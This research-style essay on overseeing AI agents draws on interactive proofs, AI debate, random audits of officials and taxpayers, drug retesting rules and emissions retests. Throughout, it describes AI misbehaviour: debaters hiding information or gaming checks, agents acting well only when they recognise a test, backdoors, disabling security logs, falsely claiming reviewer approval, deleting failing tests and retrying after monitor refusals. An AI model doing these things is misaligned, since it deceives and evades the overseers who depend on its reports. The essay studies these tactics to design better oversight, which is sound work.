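Bellare and colleagues also describe cards that are safe to reset. One type signs any document the verifier chooses, and always produces the same signature for the same document. Resetting this card is useless, because signatures on different documents don't combine to reveal the key. An agent's answers may not combine to reveal anything either, since it can deny meaning any harm each time an overseer resets it and asks.

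### Why separate copies make lying harder

A verifier can check more with several provers than with one. Fortnow, Rompel and Sipser explain why in *On the Power of Multi-Prover Interactive Protocols* by comparing the provers to two suspects whom detectives question in separate rooms, so that neither can adjust a story to fit the other's.

In the coloring example, questioning two separate copies of the prover can replace the sealed envelopes. Suppose the verifier picks a random link and asks one copy for the colors at its ends. A prover with no valid coloring can answer "red and blue" every time. So the verifier also picks one of the two points at random and asks a second copy, which can't see the first conversation, for its color. The second copy knows only which point the verifier asked about, so its possible answers amount to one fixed coloring of the whole network.

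If no valid coloring exists, that fixed coloring has at least one link whose ends match. When the verifier picks such a link, the first copy must either admit that the ends match or give at least one end a different color than the second copy would. The chance that the verifier asked the second copy about that end is at least 50%. With 1,000 links, each round therefore has at least a 1 in 2,000 chance of exposing the lie, and about 9,200 rounds reduce the chance of missing it to 1%.

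The copies can agree on a story beforehand, because the protocol requires only that the second copy not know what the verifier asked the first. In *Non-Deterministic Exponential Time Has Two-Prover Interactive Protocols*, Babai, Fortnow and Lund describe a general version in which the verifier puts all its questions to one prover, then picks one at random and repeats it to the other to check that the answers match. If the verifier asks 100 questions per round, a false claim has about a 1% chance of being exposed each round, and 500 rounds bring the chance of missing it below 1%. The provers can talk to each other between rounds.

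Two separated provers are therefore equivalent to a written proof, fixed in advance, that the verifier can consult at any point. A single prover can adapt each answer to the questions so far, which limits the verifier to claims in PSPACE. Babai and colleagues proved that separated provers raise the limit to NEXP, the class of claims with a written proof that may be exponentially long. A 300-symbol claim could have a proof of 2³⁰⁰ symbols, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, yet the verifier needs to read only a tiny part of it.

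A few checks are enough because the verifier asks for the proof to be encoded using polynomials, which spreads any error widely. Two different polynomials of degree 10 in one variable can agree at no more than ten points. If the verifier compares them at a point chosen at random from 1,000, it will detect the difference at least 99% of the time.

Two results in Fortnow and colleagues' paper limit what an overseer can take from this. Separated provers don't behave independently when rounds run in parallel, so an overseer who sends each copy a long list of questions at once can't simply multiply the error rates. An earlier version of the paper had wrongly assumed that parallel rounds reduce the error as fast as rounds run one after another. Human judgment is a black box, in the sense that a verifier can query it but not look inside, and Fortnow and colleagues also proved that the NEXP result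 can fail when a claim depends on a black box.

### Questioning copies in a debate

*AI safety via debate* (2018) proposed having two AI models argue opposite sides of a question in front of a human judge. If the debaters play perfectly, debate can settle any question in PSPACE, even with a judge who can do only a moderate amount of computation. The paper presents this result as an analogy, not as a prediction of what real models will achieve.

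A dishonest debater can exploit vague words. Suppose a model argues that deleting a customer database is safe because "the database is backed up". If the judge doubts that a backup exists, the model can point to a copy of the table layout. If the judge asks why deletion is safe, the model can talk as though the backup contained the customer records. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes a remedy called cross-examination, in which a debater can erase its opponent's memory of the debate and ask it to commit to whether a statement is true. The opponent then doesn't know which part of the argument is under attack, so it can't choose the more convenient meaning. In theory, cross-examination expands the class of problems that debate can solve from PSPACE to NEXP, just as separating the provers does for interactive proofs.

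Resetting a language model can be as simple as removing the earlier messages and asking again, as *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) points out. The paper proves that cross-examination lets a judge check any *T*-step computation while consulting human judgment only a fixed number of times, however large *T* is. One debater writes out the whole computation, the other points to a step it considers wrong, and the judge checks that step.

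The paper also uses isolated copies to generate fair random numbers. When a step depends on chance, each debater asks a copy of its opponent for a random number between 0 and 1, and the protocol adds the two numbers and keeps the fractional part. If either number is truly random and independent of the other, the result is also random, so neither debater can steer the computation by choosing a convenient number.

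The number of human judgments is fixed but can be enormous. When human answers vary by chance, the judge has to estimate how often people would agree with the disputed step. The paper's formula requires about 20 million samples for one dispute, even if an error of one percentage point in those estimates could shift the final result by at most one point. The proof shows that the number doesn't grow with the length of the task, but it doesn't provide a practical procedure.

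In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) count how much of a debate the judge has to read. For a circuit with about a million logic gates, 23 bits are enough. Twenty identify the gate that one debater disputes, and the other three give its inputs and output. In this paper, "cross-examination" means only pointing to an error, without erasing anyone's memory, so the limit stays at roughly PSPACE.

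They also found that a judge gains no advantage from making random choices in this setting, because the opponent already says where to look. In the coloring example, a debater who names the faulty link lets the judge find it in one check instead of thousands of random ones. This works only if the opponent can find the fault. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* describes obfuscated arguments, in which one of many steps is false but neither debater knows which. If there are 1,000 steps, the judge must again check at random, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding the false step on each check.

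### What debate leaves open

A debate can reach the right verdict and still allow a debater to pursue a hidden aim. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, studied the protocol in which debaters report probabilities. The judge has to tolerate small errors in these reports, so a debater can distort each one slightly without losing. The information hidden this way can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Rechecking any one report wouldn't reveal much, because each is within the tolerance. Holland and colleagues therefore add a check for discrepancies that persist over a series of rounds. It leaves less room for such distortion but gives the judge more work.

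Another approach would make the model choose at random among equally good answers. In a list of open problems, UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory* considers accepting only answers whose text has a particular hash value, which would leave the model fewer options. But a model could keep rewording its preferred answer until the hash matched, much as a cheating prover tries different commitments until one produces a challenge it can answer.

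Recent experiments on debate have had mixed results. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) used Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge and prompted it to start with either sound or mistaken beliefs. Debate raised accuracy by 2 to 8 percentage points when the judge started with sound beliefs and lowered it by 5 to 9 points when the judge started with mistaken ones. Final accuracy was no better than after consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) was more favorable, as its title states. It compared full debates with ones that stopped after the critic's opening statement, to separate the value of spotting an error from that of arguing about it.

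These experiments tested ordinary debate, without questioning isolated copies. Cross-examination might do better because a plain contradiction is easier to judge than a long argument. But it would still fail if the judge kept its first opinion after seeing the contradiction.

### Do copies of a real agent behave like separated provers?

Suppose an agent reports that it has read 40 supplier contracts and found nothing unusual. An overseer restores ten copies of the agent from that moment and asks each how many contracts had no end date. If the agent counted them, the copies can all read the number from its notes. If it never opened the files, each copy has to invent a number or admit it doesn't know.

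Copies of one model may still invent the same plausible number without communicating, because they have the same training and therefore the same habits. The two-prover results account for this, because the verifier treats a shared story as a fixed proof and checks it for errors. That works for a coloring, where any false story breaks a rule somewhere, but not for a false statement about the agent's intentions, which the copies can repeat without contradicting themselves.

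Honest copies will also disagree sometimes. Suppose two honest copies give different answers to 5% of questions, while copies covering up a lie differ on 30%. If the overseer asks 20 questions and treats any disagreement as suspicious, it will wrongly suspect 64% of honest agents. If it requires at least four disagreements, it will wrongly suspect only 1.6% and still catch 89% of the liars. These figures assume that disagreements are independent. Copies of a lying agent with a well-prepared story might also differ on only 5% of questions, and the test would then flag that agent no more often than an honest one.

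Exact reruns are also difficult, since a model on a shared server can answer identical requests differently. In the smart card example, if the card picked 5 in the first run but 6 in the second, the verifier would receive 5 and 60, and dividing them would give 12 instead of the secret. The overseer can avoid this problem by saving the agent's state after the agent has made its commitment, for instance by writing down a plan. Every copy then starts with the same plan, even if the model would not write the same one again.

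The rest of the world is harder to restore. An overseer can replay the responses that websites and people gave in the original run, but only while a copy keeps making the same requests. Once the copy does something new, the overseer has to simulate the response or let the copy act for real, which could mean that the same payment is sent once for every copy.

A simulated response may also show the agent that it is being tested. Researchers call a model's ability to recognize tests evaluation awareness. Evaluation awareness doesn't help a prover in the two-prover protocols, because the second prover already knows that the verifier is using it to check the first, but doesn't know which answer would match. Similarly, a copy that recognizes the question about contracts as a test still doesn't know what number the other copies will give.

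Evaluation awareness matters much more when the overseer wants to know how an agent would behave, because an agent that suspects a test can behave well until the test ends. Suppose an agent would switch off a security log on 10% of real opportunities, but recognizes 80% of tests and never does it in those. The overseer will measure a rate of 2%, and more reruns will make that estimate more precise without bringing it closer to 10%.

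Restarting from a real session gives the agent fewer clues that it is being tested than an invented scenario does, because everything before the restart actually happened. Any clues must come afterwards, such as a question that nobody would normally ask in the middle of a job. Asking such questions routinely during real work would make them less revealing.

Some behavior may never appear in reruns, even if the agent doesn't recognize any of them as tests. For example, a backdoor makes a model behave differently when it receives a particular input, and UK AISI says backdoors might be impossible to detect before that input arrives. If none of the saved sessions contains the input, an overseer can replay them all thousands of times without seeing the behavior it triggers.

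## How well do random audits of people and firms work?

Audits work largely by changing what people and firms choose to do, whereas rerunning a saved session can show what an AI agent would do. The standard explanation comes from *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1974), an economics essay first published in 1968. It treats a potential offender as someone considering a gamble. The offense brings a gain, *g*, but with probability *p* the authorities catch the offender and impose a penalty worth *f*. For someone indifferent to risk, the offense is no longer worthwhile once *p* × *f* is greater than *g*.

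At the running example's audit rate of 10%, the penalty has to exceed 10 times the gain. At 0.2%, the rate on the surface where Anthropic's cyber incidents happened, it has to exceed 500 times the gain. Becker's *p* also covers every step from audit to punishment, so if only one catch in five leads to a penalty, a 10% audit rate gives a *p* of 2%, and the penalty has to exceed 50 times the gain. Deterrence depends on the probability the offender believes in, which may be far from the true one.

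Harsh penalties can't fully make up for rare audits, even though very rare audits with very harsh penalties seem like a cheap solution under the formula. Nobody can pay a fine larger than everything they own, and a harsh penalty also falls on innocent people after a false alarm.

The rarer the wrongdoing, the larger the sample an auditor needs to find it. Suppose an agent has taken 1,000 actions and ten of them were bad. A random sample of 258 has a 95% chance of including at least one of the ten. If 100 were bad, a sample of 29 would be enough, but if only one was bad, the auditor would have to examine 950. These figures assume the auditor recognizes every bad action in the sample. An auditor who overlooks one in ten would need about 287 actions instead of 258. If only one action was bad, that auditor would have just a 90% chance of finding it even after examining all 1,000. Against a rare,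 serious fault, an auditor using small samples therefore has to rely on deterrence.

### What happens when the audit rate goes up

*Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) describes an experiment in 608 villages in East and Central Java. In 2003, the villages were preparing to surface dirt roads with government grants of about $8,800 each. Before construction began, 283 villages in randomly chosen subdistricts learned that government auditors would definitely examine their project. The rest kept the usual audit chance of about 4%.

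To measure theft independently of the auditors, engineers dug holes in the finished roads to see how much sand, rock and gravel they contained. Surveyors asked suppliers about prices and villagers about wages. Olken also built four short test roads to find out how much material is normally lost during construction when nobody steals any.

About 28% of reported road spending was missing in villages with the usual audit risk, compared with about 19% in villages that expected an audit. Estimates of the reduction ranged from about 5 to 9 percentage points, depending on which projects Olken included and how he adjusted for local differences, and the smallest estimate was not statistically significant. The threat of an audit seems to have mattered more than any corrections the auditors ordered, because villages that were also audited during construction did about as well as those that only expected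 an audit afterwards.

Almost a fifth of the money still went missing when an audit was certain. The auditors found problems in 90% of the villages, but most were skipped procedures or missing receipts, which don't prove theft. Prosecutions were rare, so officials mainly risked embarrassment at a public meeting and, in the village head's case, defeat at the next election. Olken estimated that only about 6% of spending was missing in audited villages where the head faced an election within two years. Every village in this group was audited, but Becker's *p* was much lower than 100% and the penalty varied.

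Officials also adapted to what the auditors could check. They cheated almost entirely on the quantities of materials and labor rather than on prices, which anyone can look up. The auditors didn't examine who worked on the roads, and officials who expected an audit gave more jobs to their relatives. Hiring relatives may have been a substitute for stealing, though officials may also have trusted them to work harder.

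Inviting more villagers to monitor officials reduced missing spending less than audits did. Olken invited hundreds of villagers to the meetings where officials accounted for the money, and in some villages also handed out anonymous comment forms. Attendance rose by about 40%, but missing spending hardly changed on average. The invitations reduced missing wages, which villagers had a personal reason to check, but not missing materials.

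Zamboni and Litschig (2018), in *Audit Risk and Rent Extraction*, worked with Brazil's federal audit agency to test a smaller increase in audit risk. The agency told 120 randomly chosen municipalities that it would audit 30 of them a year later, which raised their annual risk from about 5% to 25%. The share of government purchases with evidence of corruption fell by about 15 percentage points, and the share of audited money involved in corruption fell by about 10. These drops are larger than the one Olken found, even though audit risk rose only about a fifth as much. But the two studies measured corruption differently, and the Brazilian estimate relies on only 30 audited municipalities from the high-risk group.

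The same increase in risk had no measurable effect on local health services, even though patients reported absent doctors and clinics closed during opening hours. Health workers risked at most their jobs, and they could dispute what patients told the auditors. Officials who buy goods and services, by contrast, have to document each step and face fines and prison if they break the rules.

Higher audit risk didn't affect cash payments to poor families either, but that program had little cheating to deter. Neighbors and local managers can see how many children a family has and roughly how much it earns, so an audit adds little information. Zamboni and Litschig couldn't rule out that some officials moved their corruption to money that federal auditors don't examine, or postponed it until the risk fell.

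*Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) reports on an experiment with more than 40,000 Danish taxpayers. Tax officials thoroughly audited a randomly chosen half and did not audit the rest. The next year, they sent letters threatening an audit to random members of both groups. People hid almost none of the income that third parties, such as employers, report to the tax authority, but they hid a substantial share of the income that only they report. Both the audits and the letters raised self-reported income, but neither affected income that third parties report.

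### What a published schedule costs

Announcing how often audits happen can deter people, but announcing the dates lets them cheat safely on other days. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes a yearly calendar for air monitors that measure soot and other small particles. Many run only one day in six. The EPA chose a regular cycle because random dates would be harder to administer. For a polluter who reads the calendar, *p* is zero on the other five days, so no penalty, however large, is a deterrent then.

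Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite readings to compare the air on monitored and unmonitored days around 1,193 of these sites between 2001 and 2013. Pollution was 1.6% higher on unmonitored days, which is about the size of the difference between weekdays and weekends. The gap disappeared when a site closed, because pollution rose on what had been the monitored days. Areas with monitors that ran every day had no such gap.

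The average gap is small partly because the gap appears mainly when the readings matter. It was more than 7% when a county's pollution in the previous month had exceeded the annual legal limit, and close to zero when the air had recently been clean. Suppose the limit is 15 micrograms per cubic meter and a county's true average is 15.5. With a steady 7% gap, a monitor running one day in six would report about 14.6, so the county would appear to comply.

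Local governments probably contributed to this, since they face penalties if their county exceeds the limit and they can see its recent readings. On monitored days, they were about 10% more likely to issue public warnings asking people to drive less and save energy. The areas with the largest gaps also tended to have industries that could adjust their output, such as wood products.

More frequent monitoring helped. At sites monitored one day in three, the gap was less than 0.3% and not statistically significant, although Zou found signs of gaming at sites far from any daily monitor. In 1993, the EPA estimated that a site cost about $21,000 a year to run one day in six and $41,000 to run every day. Zou didn't test a random schedule, which would give every day the same one-in-six chance of being monitored without adding monitoring days.

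Air monitors can also go offline outside their normal schedule. According to Oil & Gas Watch's *EPA study* (2026), the EPA's inspector general reported in September 2025 that soot rose by about 4% when some daily monitors were offline, and by 9% at sites that collect data every third day. Polluters may have taken advantage of the gaps, but officials may also have switched monitors off when they expected bad air.

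Mu, Rubin and Zou, in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, found evidence of strategic shutdowns by comparing when monitors were off with local governments' own pollution alerts. One monitor in Jersey City had a 33% lower sampling rate on alert days. Among more than 1,300 monitors across the country, clusters in 14 metropolitan areas showed a similar pattern. The audit rate is therefore a poor measure of oversight if the people being audited can decide when the monitor runs.

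### After the auditors leave

Brazil's regular audits let researchers see how one audit affects later behavior. Since 2003, the federal audit agency has chosen municipalities in public lotteries, then randomly picked which of their federally funded projects to inspect. The inspections cover the previous three to four years, so most of the spending is over before a mayor learns which projects the auditors will check. By February 2015, the agency had carried out 2,241 audits in 1,949 municipalities.

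*Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (Avis, Ferraz and Finan, 2018) compared municipalities being audited for the first time with ones that had been audited before. Corruption was 8% lower in the previously audited group. The earlier audit probably caused the difference, because lotteries decided which municipalities were in each group and both groups had faced the same risk of the later audit.

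Mayors didn't know how many lotteries the government would hold, so they had to judge their audit risk from experience. If they had known the true risk, an earlier audit should have had little lasting effect, because it didn't change their chance of being drawn again. Mayors also learned from each other. In places with local media to spread the news, one additional audit in a neighboring municipality reduced corruption by 7.5%, almost as much as an audit of the municipality itself.

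Avis and colleagues estimate that fear of legal consequences explains 72% of the reduction in corruption. An audit increased the chance of later legal action by 20%. Their model predicts that raising the audit risk by 10% would reduce corruption by 14.6% among first-term mayors, who can run for reelection, and by 9.3% among second-term mayors, who can't. Raising the legal costs of corruption by 10% would reduce it by about 9.8%. But past audits had no detectable effect on ordinary mismanagement, which is harder to deter because officials don't usually choose it for gain.

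American tax audits also increase what people pay in later years. Using randomly selected audits, Boning, Hendren and colleagues (2025) found in *A Welfare Analysis of Tax Audits Across the Income Distribution* that the increase in audited people's future tax payments was worth at least three times as much as the money from the original audit. They estimate that, with later payments included, an extra dollar spent auditing people in the top tenth of incomes brings in more than $12, compared with $5 for people in the bottom half.

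Other effects have faded. Zamboni and Litschig describe research on Puerto Rico, where officials can foresee when auditors will come. Audits shortly before an election reduced corruption by about 67% at first, but by later rounds those municipalities were as corrupt as those audited after the election. In India, a nongovernmental organization recorded whether nurses were present at randomly chosen clinics. Absences fell in the short run, but after eighteen months the program had no effect, because its own administrators had undermined it.

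An audit can encourage cheating if people conclude that another won't come soon. In laboratory games where players report an income and face random audits, researchers have often seen honesty drop right after an audit. They call this the bomb-crater effect, after soldiers who sheltered in fresh craters because they believed no shell would land in the same place twice.

If each draw is independent, this belief is wrong. At a 10% audit rate, a player who has just been audited still has a 10% chance of another audit in the next round. But the belief would be right if an auditor worked through a list of 1,000 firms, choosing 100 new ones each year. A firm audited in the first year would be safe for the next nine, and the last 100 firms would know they were about to be audited. The games involve small sums, and the Brazilian, Danish and American audits improved later behavior on average, though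 some people could still have cheated more.

### When the audited party is software

Deterrence depends on people who remember an audit, expect another and have something to lose, and an AI agent may not meet any of those conditions. A new session often starts with no memory of earlier ones, so a penalty in one has no effect on the next unless someone retrains the model or tells the agent what happened. An overseer could easily tell every agent in its instructions about earlier agents that were caught, much as local media told Brazilian mayors about audits nearby. An agent might take this as a reason to behave well, or it might use it only to learn what the auditors look for.

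The available penalties are also limited. Suppose an agent cares only about finishing its task, and the worst an overseer can do is end the run. At a 10% audit rate, an agent with a 60% chance of finishing honestly would still benefit from any forbidden shortcut that raised this chance above about 67% in unaudited runs. An agent with no honest way to finish would lose nothing by trying one.

Many failures aren't choices that a penalty could deter. When an agent deletes the wrong folder by mistake or follows an instruction hidden in a web page, the failure is more like the mismanagement in Brazil's projects than the corruption. Audits can help with these failures only by finding them so that people can fix the cause. The field studies are less encouraging here, since the improvement in Olken's experiment appeared to come from the threat of an audit.

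Fixing the cause is much easier with software, though, because copies of one model share a policy, meaning they tend to act the same way in the same situation. Suppose 1,000 copies each take the same bad action once, and auditors examine 0.2% of actions at random. Each copy has a 99.8% chance of escaping detection, but the auditors have an 86% chance of catching at least one. If the overseer then retrains or withdraws the model, all 1,000 copies are corrected, whereas a tax authority can't correct a thousand taxpayers by auditing one of them. The correction affects only future actions, however.

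Overseers of AI agents can also keep much better records than most auditors of people have. When the scaffold writes a log that the agent can't alter, the log is like the income reports that Danish employers send to the tax authority. The agent's own summary is closer to self-reported income. Some coding agents have falsely claimed that a reviewer approved their actions, and an overseer can check such a claim against the log. Olken's auditors often had only a missing receipt as evidence, but a complete log shows which commands ran and in what order. If the overseer stores the log, a better monitor can examine it months later and may catch something that today's monitors miss.

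Even a complete log may not show why an agent acted. If an agent deletes a failing test, the log will show the deletion, but not necessarily whether the agent did it because the test was obsolete or to hide a fault. As with the disputed clinic hours in Brazil, more audits won't deter much if the auditors can't tell which explanation is true.

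## What happens when a failed test can simply be taken again?

Drug manufacturers test their own products and can retest a batch that fails, whereas the officials in Java and Brazil couldn't order a fresh audit after a bad one. An agent whose command a monitor has refused is in much the same position as the manufacturers, because both lose far less by trying again than by giving up the work.

### The Barr Laboratories case

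Before US manufacturers sell a batch of a drug, they have to show that it meets its specifications. A typical specification is that the tablets contain between 90% and 110% of the labeled amount of the active ingredient. In 1992, the government asked the U.S. District Court for the District of New Jersey to suspend or recall many products of Barr Laboratories, a generic drug maker that Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspectors had criticized for years. Judge Alfred Wolin's February 1993 opinion in *United States of America v. Barr Laboratories Inc* describes how Barr handled failed tests.

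Barr used to discard a failing result if a retest passed. By the time of the hearings, it had a stricter procedure for chemical tests. Staff first looked for a laboratory error. If they couldn't find one, two other analysts retested the same sample. If both retests passed, Barr averaged the three results and released the batch if the average was also within the limits. If the average was outside them, Barr took a new sample from the batch. The industry calls this resampling, a term that has a different meaning for AI agents.

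Under this procedure, a batch with a first result of 89% and two retests of 91% would pass with an average of 90.3%. But if an instrument can't reliably distinguish 89% from 91%, the retests are no more likely to be right than the first test. An FDA inspector called it a "real gamble" to assume that the true value was 91%. Wolin ruled that Barr couldn't rely on two passes out of three, and that it was no defense that other firms did the same.

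He also rejected the government's rule, under which a single failing result condemned a batch unless the manufacturer could show the result was invalid. The government's expert accepted that the rule would apply even if one tablet failed out of a million tested, which Wolin considered extreme. He wanted manufacturers to judge each failure on the product's history and all the other test results.

The government asked for the recall of 15 batches, and Wolin ordered the recall of 12. Barr had released eight of those 12 because a new sample passed, even though the first test and the retests had failed. Wolin allowed a new sample only if there was evidence that the first one didn't represent the batch. He didn't order the recall of one of the other three batches because Barr had documented its analysts' mistakes and then repeated the test correctly.

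Another recall involved tablets of aspirin with codeine. One of the first ten tablets contained only 64.8% of the labeled codeine, when anything below 75% should normally have stopped the release. Barr tested fifty more, found nothing wrong with them, and sold the batch. When analysts retest one well-mixed sample, a pass and a fail contradict each other, so at least one result must be wrong. Here the results could all be right, because they came from different tablets and the test was meant to find out whether the tablets differed. If 2% of the tablets had been badly short of codeine, fifty good ones in a row would still have occurred 36% of the time. Similarly, fifty harmless actions by an agent don't cast doubt on a bad one that a monitor has already caught.

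### The FDA's rules for retesting

The FDA's *Guide to Inspections of Pharmaceutical Quality Control Laboratories* (1993) turned the ruling into instructions for inspectors within months, while noting that the ruling wasn't binding precedent. The agency's current advice to manufacturers is in *Investigating Out-of-Specification (OOS) Test Results for Pharmaceutical Production* (2022), which revises guidance from 2006. An out-of-specification result is one outside the required limits. The agency found that some firms repeated a test until it passed and then ignored the failures without scientific justification, a practice it calls "testing into compliance". The guidance explains binding regulations but isn't binding itself.

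A manufacturer has to investigate a failure before retesting, because the cause determines what a retest can prove. If an analyst made a dilution error, the first result isn't evidence about the batch, and a retest can replace it. If a worker left out some of the active ingredient, the first result was right, and retesting won't fix the tablets. If the investigation is inconclusive, as it often is, the manufacturer may retest but must still consider the original failure when deciding whether to release the batch.

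In the first stage of an investigation, the analyst reports the result to a supervisor, and the two of them check the method, the calculations and the instruments. The FDA wants them to do this before anyone throws away the original solutions, so they can test any explanation on the same material.

The manufacturer must also specify the maximum number of retests in writing beforehand and can't change it once results come in. If the results are still unsatisfactory after that many retests, it must reject the batch or hold it for further investigation. The FDA doesn't prescribe a number, since a more variable test may need more repeats, but many firms settled on seven. BioPharm International's *A History of the OOS Problem* (2007) blames Wolin for the rule of seven and says it had no scientific basis. The figure appears in a footnote to Wolin's opinion, which cites the FDA inspector's testimony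 that three passes out of four or five out of six wouldn't be enough to overcome a failure, but that seven out of eight might be.

The current guidance gives an example with the same numbers. A first result of 89.5% falls short of the 90% limit, and seven retests range from 98.8% to 99.1%. The manufacturer might reasonably release this batch, but only after a full investigation has found no error in the laboratory, nothing unusual in production, and no conflict with the other tests.

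The FDA objects to averaging because it can hide a failure. A first result of 89% and retests of 90% and 91% average 90%, which passes, although the retests tend to confirm that the batch is too weak. Results of 80%, 85% and 105% also average 90%, but they vary so much that the test itself may be unreliable. In both cases, the manufacturer has to judge the batch on the individual results. Averaging is acceptable if the test method specified it from the start, for instance by defining one result as the mean of three readings of the same solution.

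Some firms still break these rules. Eglovitch (2026), in *FDA warns drugmakers over contamination controls, inadequate investigations*, reports on a warning to Spa De Soleil, which makes skin products. The company had failed to properly investigate 51 bad results in just over a year, and had tested new samples to try to get passes. *FDA Warning Letter* describes a similar case at a veterinary drug manufacturer in Nebraska. After a batch failed, the firm retested three bottles, two of which also failed. It averaged the three results and released the batch.

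### Why not ban retests?

A ban on retests would waste good products. According to BioPharm International, if a specification allows two standard deviations on either side of the expected result, about 5% of good batches will fail by chance. The table compares four retest rules, assuming that a good batch passes 95% of tests, a bad one passes 30%, the results are independent, and the manufacturer retests only batches that fail the first time.

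| Rule after a first failure | Good batches rejected | Bad batches released |
|---|---|---|
| No retests | 5% | 30% |
| Up to seven retests, any pass is enough | almost none | 94% |
| Two retests, both must pass | 0.5% | 36% |
| Seven retests, all must pass | 1.5% | 30% |

The second and fourth rules allow the same number of retests, so limiting the number isn't enough. How many passes it takes to outweigh a failure matters at least as much. Requiring seven passes accepts most of the good batches that fail by chance and lets through almost no additional bad ones.

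Every retest rule in the table still releases at least 30% of bad batches, because a bad batch that passes its first test is never retested. Manufacturers have little reason to question a pass, though the FDA does ask them to be cautious about results that are barely within the limits.

BioPharm International mainly objects to having to investigate first. A laboratory that tests hundreds of good batches will get many random failures, and investigating each one takes time. Analysts may be tempted to blame a laboratory error to close the case, and a firm that does this repeatedly is in effect testing into compliance. To prevent this, the guidance requires documented evidence of the error. It also advises managers to treat frequent laboratory errors as a problem in their own right.

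### Cars that pass the second time

Vehicle emissions testing is an example of a system in which a pass cancels an earlier failure. According to the California Bureau of Automotive Repair's *Smog Check Executive Summary Report* (2025), about 960,000 cars failed their first test that year, or 8.5% of those tested. Stations carried out about 925,000 further tests, and cars failed only 15% of them.

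Wenzel (2001) notes that emissions programs retest failing cars until they pass, and that a car's emissions can vary so much that some pass without any repair. *Evaluating the long-term effectiveness of the Phoenix IM240 program* (2001) followed cars in Phoenix, Arizona, through two rounds of testing. Among cars that failed and then passed in the first round, 40% failed again two years later, half of them for the same combination of pollutants as before. Many of these cars had presumably been repaired after first failing, but repairs may not explain every pass.

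A repair can wear out in two years, so a shorter interval between tests is more informative. *Short-term emissions deterioration in the California and Phoenix I/M programs* looked at cars that came back early, often because the owner was about to sell. In California, 20% of cars that had failed and then passed a retest went on to fail within three months, compared with 5% of cars that had passed the first time. The original failure was therefore still a useful warning after the car had passed a retest.

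The rates were even higher in Phoenix, where testing was centralized. The study therefore attributes the repeat failures to variable emissions rather than to fraud. Its model estimates that as many as 74% of the cars that failed in Phoenix later passed because of this variability, without repairs. That figure depends on the model, and cars about to change owners may not be typical. Both programs kept the first failure on record, which let researchers trace it, but a car could still be certified once it passed.

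California also tests cars at the roadside, which gives the state a check that doesn't depend on the stations. The Los Angeles Times' *‘Widespread fraud’ in California’s smog test program* cites an older Sierra Research analysis, which found that 59% of cars that had failed, been repaired and then passed failed at the roadside within a year. In the California Bureau of Automotive Repair's *Smog Check Performance Report 2022* (2022), the figure for cars that had failed and then passed was 22%, compared with 15% for those that had passed the first time. The two results aren't directly comparable, since stations now check most cars by reading their onboard computers instead of measuring the exhaust. Drivers can also decline a roadside test.

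Some passes are dishonest, as in clean plugging, where a station submits data from a different car or from a device that generates passing readings. The National Academies' *Evaluating Vehicle Emissions I/M Programs* cites research showing that stations that also do repairs have an incentive to help cars pass so that customers return, even though failing a car could bring them repair work. Pierce and Snyder's *Discretion and manipulation by experts* found that when a state tightened its emissions limits, more than half of the cars newly at risk of failing passed as soon as the new limits took effect.

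California responded by scoring each station on whether the cars it certified pass their next inspection at higher rates than expected. The state sends the cars most likely to fail only to stations that meet its performance standards. Between 2016 and 2021, cases based on test data alone led to 1,036 license revocations. Cars from high-scoring stations fail roadside tests less often, though those stations may also attract owners who take better care of their cars.

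### Reruns and second opinions

Software developers have a similar problem with flaky tests, which sometimes pass and sometimes fail on the same code, perhaps because they depend on timing or a slow network. Suppose a project has 200 tests, each with a 1% chance of failing even when the code is correct. At least one will fail in 87% of runs, and developers will soon stop taking failures seriously. If the system automatically reruns each failed test once and accepts a pass, only 2% of runs will still show a false failure.

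However, some real bugs also appear only occasionally. If a timing bug makes a test fail 30% of the time and two reruns are allowed, the test must fail three times in a row to block the code, which happens only 2.7% of the time. The first failure usually stays in a log, but developers may never look there if the final result is a pass. A team can keep the benefit of reruns by listing every test that passed only on a rerun and assigning someone to find out why.

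Companies can also get another judgment by going to a different judge. A company that expects a critical opinion from its auditor may look for a more agreeable one, which accountants call opinion shopping. A bond issuer can ask several rating agencies for a preliminary view and hire the most generous. This inflates ratings even if every agency is honest. If three agencies make independent, unbiased errors with the same standard deviation, the highest of their ratings will be too high by 0.85 standard deviations on average. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the average excess is still 0.6 standard deviations.

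Investors may never learn about the preliminary ratings that an issuer turned down. The rules on changing auditors are stricter. A listed company in the US can still switch, but it has to announce the change and disclose any recent disagreements with the old auditor.

### Rules that recur

The stricter systems require a reason to believe that the next test will be more informative than the last. The FDA requires an investigation, and Georgia's emissions program asks for evidence that something about the car has changed. According to *After You Test*, from Georgia's Clean Air Force, owners should get any necessary repairs done and bring back a form completed by the repair technician. They get one free retest if they return to the original station within 30 days.

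A record of the first failure helps only if it affects a later decision. In Phoenix it didn't, and cars with a known problem got the same certificate as the rest. The FDA requires manufacturers to weigh the failure alongside the retests, and US disclosure rules let investors do the same when a company changes auditors.

Regulators also revisit failures that the inspected party has dismissed. The FDA's *Tower Laboratories Ltd* (2025) orders an independent review of every failing result the company had invalidated for unexpired products still on the US market. The Pink Sheet's *Barr Labs Out-of-Spec Test Results for All Reintroduced Products Must Be Reported* describes a later court order that left Barr with even less control, requiring it to report every failing result on its reintroduced products for two years after the FDA approved their validation.

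Limits on retesting apply only while another test could turn a failure into a pass. Once a manufacturer has rejected a batch, the FDA lets it run as many tests as it likes to find out what went wrong.

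## What do today's coding agents and their monitors do after a refusal?

Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, two widely used coding agents, each come with a second model that can refuse the agent's riskier actions. Both agents can continue after a refusal, up to a limit. The companies built these monitors because asking users for permission had become a weak check. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of permission prompts. Inside OpenAI, Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of Codex users had allowed every command beginning with "python", which covers almost anything a computer can do.

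### Two monitors and their error rates

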